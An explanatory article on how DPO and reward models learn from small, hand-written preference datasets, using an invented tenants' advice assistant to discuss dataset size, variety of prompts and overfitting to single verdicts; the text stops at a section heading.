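# Pitfalls of Small, Self-Made Preference Datasets for Adapting Language Models to a Domain

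## What is a small preference dataset, and how does a model learn from it?

A preference dataset is a collection of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt (a question or request) and two answers, one of which a person has marked as better. The better answer is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers use these pairs to adjust a language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Training on the pairs changes these probabilities, with the aim of making the model's answers more like the chosen ones. Companies and research institutes collect hundreds of thousands of pairs to shape general assistants. A single developer can also write a few hundred by hand to make an existing model behave well in one domain, such as housing advice or clinical notes.

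The main reason to work with pairs is that people can often recognise the behaviour they want long before they can specify it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted a method for tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it. They asked people which of two short clips of a simulated robot or a video game was better, and found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than numerical scores. The approach grew into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as a method for problems that are hard to specify. Housing advice is one such problem. Someone who has worked on a tenants' helpline sees at once that an answer is too confident, but would struggle to write down how confident it should be.

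Developers who write their own pairs give up part of this advantage. The people in the 2017 experiments only judged, and typically took three to five seconds per comparison. A developer who writes both answers has to demonstrate the good one and invent a plausible bad one. The 2018 follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, counts demonstration as the heavier burden but puts the information from comparisons at only a few hundred bits per hour of human work. A verdict between two answers carries at most one bit, so 300 verdicts carry at most 300 bits. Anything more that a dataset of 300 pairs can teach has to come from the wording of the prompts and answers.

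### Three hundred pairs for a tenants' adviser

In an invented example, a developer is building an assistant that advises tenants. They list 60 topics, such as deposits, repairs, rent increases and landlords' visits, and write five pairs for each, 300 in all. They use 250 pairs for training and keep the other 50, the held-out pairs, for testing. Here is one of the 300, about landlords' visits.

| Part of the pair | Text |
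|---|---|
| Prompt | My landlord texted that he's coming tomorrow morning to show the flat to buyers. I work nights and I'll be asleep. Do I have to let him in? |
| Chosen answer | Possibly not tomorrow. In many places a landlord has to give notice before a visit that isn't an emergency, but how much depends on where you live and on your tenancy agreement. Which country or state are you in? Meanwhile, look in the agreement for a clause on access, and reply to him in writing with a time that suits you better. If he comes in anyway, note the date and time and contact a local tenants' advice service. |
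| Rejected answer | No. Your landlord has to give you 24 hours' notice on paper, and a text doesn't count. You can refuse, and change the locks if he keeps trying. |

The developer wrote this pair to teach the model to find out where the tenant lives before stating a rule. But the chosen answer is also about three times as long as the rejected one, ends with a referral, and doesn't open with a flat "No". The dataset doesn't record the reason for the choice, and training uses only the prompt, the two answers, and which answer was preferred.

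### From comparisons to a score

To learn from comparisons, a training method needs some assumption about what produces them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and that the gap between two rewards fixes how often a person will prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

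The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A reward gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both answers' rewards doesn't change the probability.

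The model is a simplification. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that it rules out circular preferences, although people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It also implies that people almost never make mistakes when the gap is wide, but they do make them even on easy comparisons. The 2017 experiments allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, but the standard losses below don't allow for it.

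A reward model is a network trained to supply the missing scores. Typically it is a language model with an extra final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small, and for a reward model $r_\phi$ with adjustable weights $\phi$ it is

$$L_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer ("w" for winner), $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over all training pairs. The loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen answers well above the rejected ones.

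In classic RLHF the reward model then acts as a judge. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A reward model is only reliable on answers resembling those it was trained on, so the objective subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the language model as it stood at the start. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler), which Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, define as the average logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. Written as a sum over all possible answers $y$, it is

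$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_y p(y)\,\big(\log p(y) - \log q(y)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the trained model's distribution over answers and $q$ the reference model's. Two identical distributions have a divergence of 0. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the trained model splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.37.

### Direct preference optimisation

Most small projects skip the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train the language model directly on the pairs. This method, DPO, needs little more setup than ordinary fine-tuning.

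The derivation starts from the classic objective, reward minus $\beta$ times KL divergence. For any reward $r$, the language model that does best on it has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The symbol $\pi(y \mid x)$ stands for the probability that a model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The best model is thus the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1, and computing it would mean summing over every possible answer. Turning the equation round gives the reward in terms of the two models:

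$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains goes into the reward-model loss in place of $r_\phi$, and the result, with its terms regrouped by model, is the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_\theta - g_{\text{ref}})\big)\big], \qquad g_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

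Here $\pi_\theta$ is the language model being trained and $\theta$ its weights. The gap $g_\theta$ is the log-probability that this model gives to the chosen answer minus the log-probability it gives to the rejected answer, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the same gap for the reference model. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin, which is how much more the trained model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than the reference model did, scaled by $\beta$. *LSC-DPO* (2026) writes the loss for a single pair as $-\log \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is this margin.

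The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is tiny for a hundred tokens, so programs work with logarithms. For the landlord pair, suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −180 and the shorter rejected answer −70. Before the first update, the trained model is identical to the reference model, so both gaps are −110 and the margin is 0. Every DPO run therefore starts with a loss of $-\log 0.5 = \ln 2$, about 0.693, whatever the pairs contain.

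Suppose that after a few updates the chosen answer has risen to −177 and the rejected one has fallen to −72. The gap between them has moved by 3 + 2 = 5 in favour of the chosen answer, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.5 and the loss has dropped to 0.474. The table shows how the run continues.

| Change in the log-probability gap | Margin at β = 0.1 | σ(margin) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
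| 5 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.474 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

The loss measures change from the reference model, so a low loss doesn't mean that the model now gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. In the second row, the exact rejected text is still far more probable than the chosen text (−72 against −177). Rafailov and colleagues showed that each pair influences the weights in proportion to one minus the value in the third column, so a pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin has little further influence. That influence never quite reaches zero, which is one reason DPO can fit a small set of pairs too closely.

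The parameter $\beta$ determines how much the probabilities must change to produce a given margin. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 2 requires the gap to move by 20; at $\beta = 0.01$, it requires 200. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the model move farther from the reference model before the loss levels off.

This choice and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, both matter a good deal. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters under a grid of values for the two settings. The best and worst results were about 295 Elo points apart, so by the Bradley-Terry formula the best model would win roughly 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. The worst settings made the model worse than it was before DPO. These runs used about a quarter of a million pairs, so they are weak evidence of the spread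 to expect with 250. But good settings did not carry over reliably even from one large dataset to another, so the tenants' developer has no strong reason to trust values copied from a published recipe.

The reference model constrains the trained model less in DPO than the derivation might suggest. In classic RLHF, the KL penalty applies to answers that the model writes during training. In DPO, the model writes no answers during training, and the loss uses only the probabilities of the answers in the dataset, here 500 texts. Raheja and Pochhi state formally that the KL constraint holds at the ideal solution but is not enforced during training. The loss therefore has no term that measures whether the tenants' adviser has started to answer medical questions differently.

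### What the developer starts from

DPO usually comes after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The SFT loss for each example is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The developer could use SFT on the 250 chosen answers alone, but the rejected answers would not be used, because SFT has no way to mark an answer as bad. In Lambert's account, SFT teaches format and basic instruction-following, while preference training mostly teaches style and taste.

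SFT is also useful when the pairs are hand-written. In the standard DPO recipe, the reference model generates both answers and a person only ranks them. The reference model may give very low probability to the developer's own prose, and according to Raheja and Pochhi, the reward implied by DPO is poorly calibrated on such text. For pairs from an outside source, Rafailov and colleagues first ran SFT on the chosen answers and used the resulting model as the reference.

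Small teams also rarely update all of a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, for example, it trains two thin matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. The developer then trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. On the largest version of GPT-3, *LoRA* (2021) reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and a third of the memory. LoRA also suits DPO because switching off the addition restores the reference model, so the developer doesn't need a second copy.

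The model that the tenants' developer downloads will normally have been through SFT and preference training already, including safety training, on data the developer did not write. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) notes that most makers of leading models don't publish their preference data. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 259,922 DPO prompts for its general assistant, about 26,700 of them on safety, and some 110,000 safety prompts for SFT. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), which reuses the DPO data, describes the safety pairs as teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with a cyberattack, and to keep answering harmless questions that contain alarming words.

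Other general-purpose datasets vary widely in size, but all are far larger than 300 pairs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators, the people who decide which answer is better. Three to five annotators judged each comparison independently. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trains its reward models from a pool of 40 million pairs. The tenants' project has one annotator, who also wrote the answers.

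Some published experiments have used datasets about as small as the developer's. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) ran DPO on sets of 65, 97 and 325 pairs. The largest set had five pairs for each of 65 prompts, which is almost the same structure as the tenants' dataset. The model was GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and the task was to continue Shakespeare's sonnets.

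## How much can a few hundred pairs teach?

A few hundred pairs can probably shift a habit that runs through all of them, such as asking where a tenant lives before stating a rule. There is much less evidence that they can teach a judgement the model must make anew in each case, such as whether a particular landlord has given enough notice. Few researchers have tested this directly. Most studies of dataset size start above a thousand pairs, and the smaller domain projects usually take at least one answer in each pair from a model.

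### Five pairs for each prompt

In Feng and Yang's sonnet experiment, each prompt was the first three lines of a Shakespeare sonnet. The chosen answer was the rest of the real poem, and the rejected answer was a continuation written by the model. They scored the results with chrF, which measures how much a text overlaps with the original in short runs of characters, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training pairs | Different prompts | chrF after SFT | Best chrF after DPO | Gain |
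|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 97 | 41.75 | 41.94 | 0.19 |
| 65 | 65 | 41.46 | 41.74 | 0.28 |
| 325 | 65 | 41.46 | 41.46 | 0 |

The starting scores differ because SFT used all 131 training sonnets in the top row but only half of them in the other two rows, leaving the rest for DPO.

None of these gains is clearly larger than chance variation. When Feng and Yang ran one SFT model under 20 random seeds, its chrF varied with a standard deviation of 0.28. They also reported the best of several checkpoints on only 12 poems, which slightly inflates DPO's results. With 325 pairs, no checkpoint beat the SFT model.

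In that set, each real poem appeared five times, each time paired with a slightly different attempt by the model. Feng and Yang think this repetition over-reinforced a narrow set of prompts and made training unstable.

It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to a current model. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, and Feng and Yang's printed loss omits the reference model, so their method may differ from standard DPO. chrF rewards matching Shakespeare's own words, which a good continuation needn't do. Still, the tenants' developer can easily avoid the problem with the 325 pairs by writing a new question for each of the five pairs on a topic.

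### What happens with thousands of pairs

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found something close to a minimum dataset size. They trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 comparisons. Human labels would have cost too much at that scale, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and labeled whichever answer it scored higher as the chosen one.

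With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small reward models hardly improved on chance, which corresponds to a loss of 0.693. Above that threshold, they all improved with more data. The larger models did not reach the threshold with much less data than the smaller ones, although Gao and colleagues note that this contradicted other results inside OpenAI and may be an artefact of their set-up.

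They also checked whether the small datasets had simply given the models too few training steps. Four passes over the same data produced the same gold score as one pass, while one pass over four times as much data produced a substantially higher score. Feng and Yang saw a similar pattern in supervised fine-tuning for deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. In about 14 minutes of training, two passes over 283,000 examples gave an F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy, out of 100) of 86.2, while ten passes over a tenth of the data gave 82.3.

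The tenants' developer shouldn't treat 2,000 pairs as a minimum for DPO today. The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models, which are much weaker than those a small team can now download. A reward model also has to learn to produce scores through a new final layer, whereas DPO adjusts probabilities that the language model already has. Both answers in each of Gao and colleagues' pairs came from the same model, so the answers in many pairs probably differed only slightly. If a developer writes a deliberately bad answer, the two answers are easier to tell apart. The result about repeated passes is more likely to carry over, since it doesn't depend on where the threshold lies.

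Bernardelle and Demartini (2024), in *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*, used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of each of three public datasets and of the three combined. They measured improvement as the percentage of comparisons the trained model won against the original, minus the percentage it lost.

| Dataset | Training pairs at 100% | Average improvement | Peak improvement |
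|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 6,048 | 4.9 | 7.5 |
| Questions and answers | 10,320 | 3.9 | 8.5 |
| Questions and answers, larger | 50,880 | 7.6 | 8.3 |
| All three combined | 67,248 | 15.4 | 19.1 |

The largest single dataset had eight times as many pairs as the smallest, but its peak was only 0.8 points higher. The combined dataset had only a third more pairs than the largest one, but its peak was more than twice as high. Bernardelle and Demartini attribute this to variety. As in the sonnet experiment, the variety of the pairs seems to matter more than their number.

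The results also depended on which data was sampled. Bernardelle and Demartini repeated every run with three random samples, and on the combined dataset one of the three followed a noticeably different course from the others. The average improvement also dipped at 60% of the data before recovering. Even their smallest subset, 20% of the conversations, had about 1,210 pairs, four times as many as the tenants' developer has written. Variation between samples is likely to be worse with 300.

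Other experiments show that the gains can flatten out early. In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025), DPO models trained on 5,000, 15,000 and 20,000 pairs scored 80.6, 80.9 and 80.3 on one measure of instruction-following. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on a random tenth of a large human preference dataset scored 0.680 on a standard test, against 0.711 for the whole dataset. These results are encouraging for anyone who can't collect more data, but a tenth of that dataset is still many thousands of pairs, and neither experiment tested a dataset as small as a hand-written one.

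### A limit on the gain

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a formula for how quickly the returns diminish. They imagine a large collection of possible answers, each with a hidden reward. The rewards are independent of each other and follow a normal distribution. A new prompt makes some of the answers relevant, and the trained model has to choose among those. Its average gain in reward over the reference model, $\Delta$, then has an upper limit:

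$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the hidden rewards, so it measures how much better a good answer is than an average one.
- $K$ is the largest KL divergence that the trained model may have from the reference model.
- $M$ is the number of comparisons in the dataset.
- $p$ is the probability that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt.
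- $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\min$ picks the smaller of the two quantities in the braces.

The part with $M$ comes from counting. A dataset of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different answers, and on average at most $2pM$ of them are relevant to a new prompt. Even if the comparisons identified the best of these, the model could do no better than pick it. The best of 10 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54σ above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51σ above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24σ above, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

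The part with $K$ limits the gain however much data there is, because a model that has to stay close to the reference model can't concentrate on the best answers. For example, moving from an even split between two answers to a 90:10 split is a divergence of about 0.37, which allows a gain of at most 0.86σ. A larger $K$ allows a larger gain, but beyond about $\log(pM)$ the model risks over-optimisation, where it keeps scoring better on what it has learned from the pairs while its answers get no better or get worse.

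Aouad and colleagues focus on $M$ and treat $p$ as a stylised measure of how well the data carries over from one prompt to another. For a small dataset, though, $p$ matters a lot. The table gives the limit for three values of $p$, assuming $K$ is large enough not to matter.

| Chance that an answer is relevant (p) | Limit at 300 comparisons | Limit at 30,000 comparisons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
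| 1 | 3.58σ | 4.69σ | 1.3 |
| 1/60 | 2.19σ | 3.72σ | 1.7 |
| 1/1000 | 0.97σ | 2.87σ | 3.0 |

The middle row fits a tenants' dataset in which each answer is useful for only one of the 60 topics. In the top row, every answer is relevant to every question, and a hundred times as much data raises the limit by less than a third. A small dataset is at a much greater disadvantage when answers on one topic help little with others.

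Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-designed dataset can achieve a gain of the same order as the limit, provided that $p\sqrt{2M}$ is at least 4. With 300 comparisons, $p$ must be at least about 1/6. Their design compares each of 24 answers with every other, which uses 276 comparisons and produces a full ranking.

The theory leaves out generalization to new answers, which is what a developer most hopes for. It treats rewards as independent, so a comparison between two answers gives no information about any answer outside the dataset. A real language model can learn from the landlord pair that answers are better when they ask for the tenant's location, and apply this to answers it has never seen. The formula therefore does not set an upper limit on what a real model can learn from 300 pairs. It is useful because it suggests the shape of the curve, which Aouad and colleagues then tested.

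They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to judge comparisons and trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of them. For each of 128 new prompts, each small model selected the answer it rated highest from up to 8,192 samples, and the large model scored the selected answer. With the 0.6-billion-parameter model, a curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, compared with 99.0% for a curve in $\log M$, 80.3% for one in $\sqrt{M}$, and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. The results for the larger models favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ somewhat more clearly, and the trend held when they deliberately added noise to the verdicts. With either logarithmic curve, returns diminish very quickly as $M$ grows.

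At 300 comparisons $\sqrt{\log M}$ is 2.39, and at 30,000 it is 3.21, which is 34% more. The ratio of the gains also depends on the fitted curve's intercept, $a$, so the experiment doesn't show that 300 pairs bring three quarters of the benefit of 30,000. If $a$ were $-2b$, for example, the gain at 30,000 would be about three times the gain at 300. The experiment started at 600 comparisons, so 300 is also outside the tested range.

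Those 600 comparisons are also a poor match for a hand-written dataset because they came from only two prompts. Aouad and colleagues used 300 pairs of answers for every prompt and enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, up to 1,000. Training the reward model on the smallest dataset took a single update. Because the number of pairs and the number of prompts grew together, we can't tell from the experiment which of the two produced the gains. A developer with 300 pairs, each from a different prompt, has fewer pairs than the smallest dataset they tested, but a number of prompts well within their range. The sonnet results and the combined dataset of Bernardelle and Demartini suggest that the number of prompts may be the better guide, but nobody has shown this for datasets of a few hundred pairs.

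### Small datasets in real domains

Medicine has the most relevant published projects. *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with SFT followed by DPO on several clinical tasks. *Enhancing biomarker based oncology trial matching using large language models* (Alkhoury, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to extract genetic markers from descriptions of cancer trials. Outside medicine, *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Gupta, Kumar and Sinha, 2026) trained a model to recognise social media posts that set groups against each other.

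The table shows their scores before and after DPO. Most are F1 scores, here from 0 to 1, which combine precision (the share of the model's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of the true cases it finds). The marker scores are F2, which gives recall more weight. Scores for different tasks aren't comparable.

| Task | Training pairs | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible urinary infection, Llama 3 | 300 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
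| Possible urinary infection, Mistral | 300 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Doctor or assistant to reply, Llama 3 | 1,300 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Urgent message or not, Llama 3 | 1,300 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Urgent message or not, Mistral | 1,300 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Markers that a trial requires | 92 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Markers that rule a patient out | 92 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Polarising post or not | 330 | 0.780 | 0.789 |
| Polarising post or not, unfiltered pairs | 721 | 0.780 | 0.764 |

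SFT had the clearest success with about 300 examples. Llama 3 scored 0.63 at recognising a possible urinary infection before any training, and 0.98 after it was trained to imitate 300 correct answers. That left almost no room for DPO to improve the score. The task was also simple, since a case counted as an infection if the patient had both white blood cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. GPT-4 drafted all the training and test cases, and three physicians then edited them. A developer whose task can be written as a rule like this may not need preference pairs.

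DPO did much better at sorting real patient messages. With 1,300 examples, SFT barely changed Llama 3's score for choosing whether a message should go to a doctor or a medical assistant, and DPO then raised it from 0.58 to 0.74. Mistral reached 0.66. A single physician labelled all the messages, which makes this the published result most like a developer's own project, although it used over four times as many pairs. The test used the same physician's labels, so the gain measures agreement with one person.

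Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT is enough for tasks that depend on associating words, and that DPO's wrong examples help with more complex patterns. Their results fit this idea, but the complex tasks also had far more data. Clinical reasoning, where DPO raised Llama 3 from 28% to 36%, had 4,095 training examples. These experiments don't show whether DPO would have helped with 300 messages, or with infections if SFT had left more room for improvement.

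With 92 pairs, DPO made the cancer-trial model worse. Precision on required markers fell from 1.00 to 0.65, so about a third of the markers it now listed as required were wrong. Alkhoury and colleagues blame overfitting to a small dataset, but the way they made the pairs may also have contributed. The chosen answer was a person's annotation, and the rejected answer was the model's own output for the same trial, whether or not it was right. Since the model was already nearly perfect at finding required markers, many of the rejected answers probably contained a correct list.

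This can't be the whole explanation. Alkhoury and colleagues made the rejected answers in the same way when they added examples written by GPT-4, for a total of 156 training pairs. The scores were then 0.90 for required markers and 0.93 for excluded ones. Both runs used a test set of just 50 trials and had no SFT run for comparison.

*Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) describes a more careful design. The training data was 200 annotated clinical notes, and a pair entered the preference dataset only if the SFT model had made a mistake, so every rejected answer was a real error. In *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024), three physicians gave preferences in the more usual sense. They picked the best and worst of three notes by the model and made small corrections to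 the best one before training. In both designs the model supplies most of the text, so the annotators have much less to write and the training pairs include the model's own typical faults.

For teaching and customer service, the nearest published projects trained on pairs that nobody wrote by hand. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) had 337 pairs with human verdicts, roughly as many as the tenants' developer, but used them all for testing. Its training pairs came from an automatic ranking (2,979 pairs) or from a model's rewrites (11,346). *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) used DPO on a customer-service agent, a model that carries out tasks such as changing a booking. In retail, the share of conversations in which the agent took all the right actions rose from 41% to 46%, but only after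 16 attempts with different settings, one of which reduced the banking score to 0.01.

Two of these projects also show that DPO can make a model worse when the pairs don't match the way the model is used. The customer-service agent's score fell from 0.349 to 0.296 when the training prompts lacked an instruction that was present in use. Gupta and colleagues made pairs in which the model explained its reasoning before giving a verdict. These pairs helped a model that already wrote explanations, but they lowered the score from 0.781 to 0.699 for a model that gave only verdicts.

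### Habits and judgements

If every chosen answer in the tenants' 300 pairs asks where the tenant lives and no rejected answer does, the model gets 300 examples of that one habit. Whether a text message counts as notice may come up in only one pair. The number of pairs that bear on a lesson is therefore a better guide to what the model will learn than the size of the dataset.

The polarisation experiment shows how easily a few hundred pairs can shift a model's general tendency. Gupta and colleagues wanted their model to miss fewer polarising posts, so they ranked a correct answer above a false alarm and a false alarm above a miss. With 330 pairs, misses on the 1,452 test posts fell from 158 to 132, but false alarms rose from 137 to 155, so total errors fell by only eight. The model had mostly become more likely to call a post polarising, with little sign that it had become better at telling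 which posts were. With 721 pairs, misses fell to 64 and false alarms rose to 274, twice the original number. These pairs had not been through the same filter, however, so the larger number of pairs may not be the only reason.

A shift like this can be what a developer wants. If a tenants' adviser sounds overconfident, making it more cautious everywhere is an improvement, up to a point. A developer may also want a shift in tone. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) describes pairs in which the rejected answer is a doctor's original reply and the chosen answer is a more soothing version. Every pair makes the same contrast, so a small number should have a large effect.

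The sonnets suggest where learning from few examples stops. After SFT on at most 131 poems, Feng and Yang's GPT-2 model used elevated vocabulary and wrote about lips, speech and love, but it kept only loosely to rhyme and metre and didn't sustain the poem's argument. A current model would do far better than GPT-2, but it might also learn word choice more easily than argument, because word choice is visible in every line and an argument depends on how all the lines fit together.

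How much a few hundred pairs can teach also depends on what the model has already learned. *MedLLM* (2026) reports that DPO sharply widened the margin between correct and incorrect answers in a medical model of about 100 million parameters, but hardly changed how many questions the model got right. The paper concludes that at this scale DPO refines distinctions the model can already make and adds no new knowledge. A larger model has more distinctions to refine. If the tenants' model has already learned that notice periods differ from place to place, a few hundred pairs may be enough to make it act on this. Five pairs on landlords' visits are unlikely to teach it the notice period in a particular city, unless one of them happens to state it.

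Some judgements are hard to learn even from experts. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), the best reward model trained on scientists' ratings of research hypotheses matched their ratings on about 61% of held-out pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. Adding pairs whose verdict followed from other pairs (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C) made the results worse. Accuracy on the training pairs rose to nearly 90%, while accuracy on new pairs stayed below 60%. Like the five rejected sonnets for each prompt, the extra pairs made the dataset larger without adding new cases.

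To teach a judgement, a dataset has to include cases where the right behaviour changes. *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does this with 1,918 Australian legal questions, each used twice in the training data. The model should normally answer when the prompt contains the correct legal text, and reply that the context is not sufficient when it contains the wrong text. In the second case, the otherwise correct answer becomes the rejected one. A model that always answers or always declines gets half of these pairs wrong.

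The tenants' developer could do the same with location by stating it in some of the prompts and preferring answers that use it. If none of the 300 prompts mentions where the tenant lives, a model that always asks will fit every pair, and it may keep asking people who have just said they live in Leeds. Held-out questions with and without a location would then show whether the model has learned to ask only when the location is missing.

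## Why does training fit the pairs too closely?

Each pair in a small dataset usually records one person's verdict, and the DPO loss treats that verdict as certain. The loss also keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' probabilities widens, however wide it already is. Given enough updates, training keeps widening the gap long after it has stopped matching what people prefer.

### One verdict looks like certainty

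Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, explain the problem with a prompt that has two answers, one of which always wins. In the Bradley-Terry model, a win is only certain when the reward gap is infinite. The formula for the best model then gives the odds of the rejected answer against the chosen one:

$$\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi(y_w)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}\; e^{-(r_w - r_l)/\beta}$$

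An infinite gap makes the exponential zero, so the best model never produces the rejected answer. Raising β doesn't prevent this, because infinity divided by a larger number is still infinity. The KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model close to the reference model, therefore has no effect at any strength.

Most preferences are less clear-cut. If 80% of qualified housing advisers would prefer the chosen answer to some question, the right margin is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, because σ(1.39) is 0.8. The average loss would be lowest at that margin if the dataset held many advisers' verdicts, split 80 to 20, but the tenants' developer has only one verdict on each question.

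| Margin | Implied share who prefer the chosen answer | Loss with verdicts split 80:20 | Loss with one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 0.500 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.649 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.007 | 0.007 |

When the labels for a pair include the 20% of raters who disagree, the loss penalizes overconfidence by rising again once the model's margin for the preferred answer passes 1.39. But if the pair has only one verdict, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Adding a few raters wouldn't reliably fix this. If 80% of raters prefer an answer, five independent raters would all choose it about 33% of the time, and ten would do so about 11% of the time. The preference would still look certain in those cases.

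Azar and colleagues checked the argument on a toy problem with three possible answers. They compared each pair of answers once, with consistent results, and ran 18,000 updates. DPO ended up putting all the probability on the top answer at every strength of the KL penalty they tested.

No language model trains for long enough to reach that limit. A pair's influence shrinks as its margin widens, so the margin grows more and more slowly. In practice, the number of updates and the learning rate determine how closely the model fits the pairs. β affects how much the margin grows during training, but doesn't set a value at which it stops growing.

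A very wide margin is sometimes justified. In the landlord pair, the rejected answer tells the tenant to change the locks, and almost every adviser would reject it. But even after the model has learned to ask where the tenant lives, it can still widen the margin and lower the loss by learning anything else that separates these 250 chosen texts from the 250 rejected ones, including particular phrases.

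In Feng and Yang's question-matching experiment, this kind of confidence led to a high loss on new examples. After 40 passes over 2,830 examples, the training loss was 0.033, but the loss on new examples was 0.770, worse than the 0.693 a model would get by giving both possible answers 50% every time. GPT-2 still got 78.7% of the new examples right, so the high loss came from being far too confident when it was wrong. With 283,000 examples and eight passes, the training loss was 0.200 and the loss on new examples was 0.280. The task was classification, but its loss also rewards ever greater confidence in a single label. Overfitting may also explain their failed DPO run with 325 pairs.

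### Giving the loss a finite target

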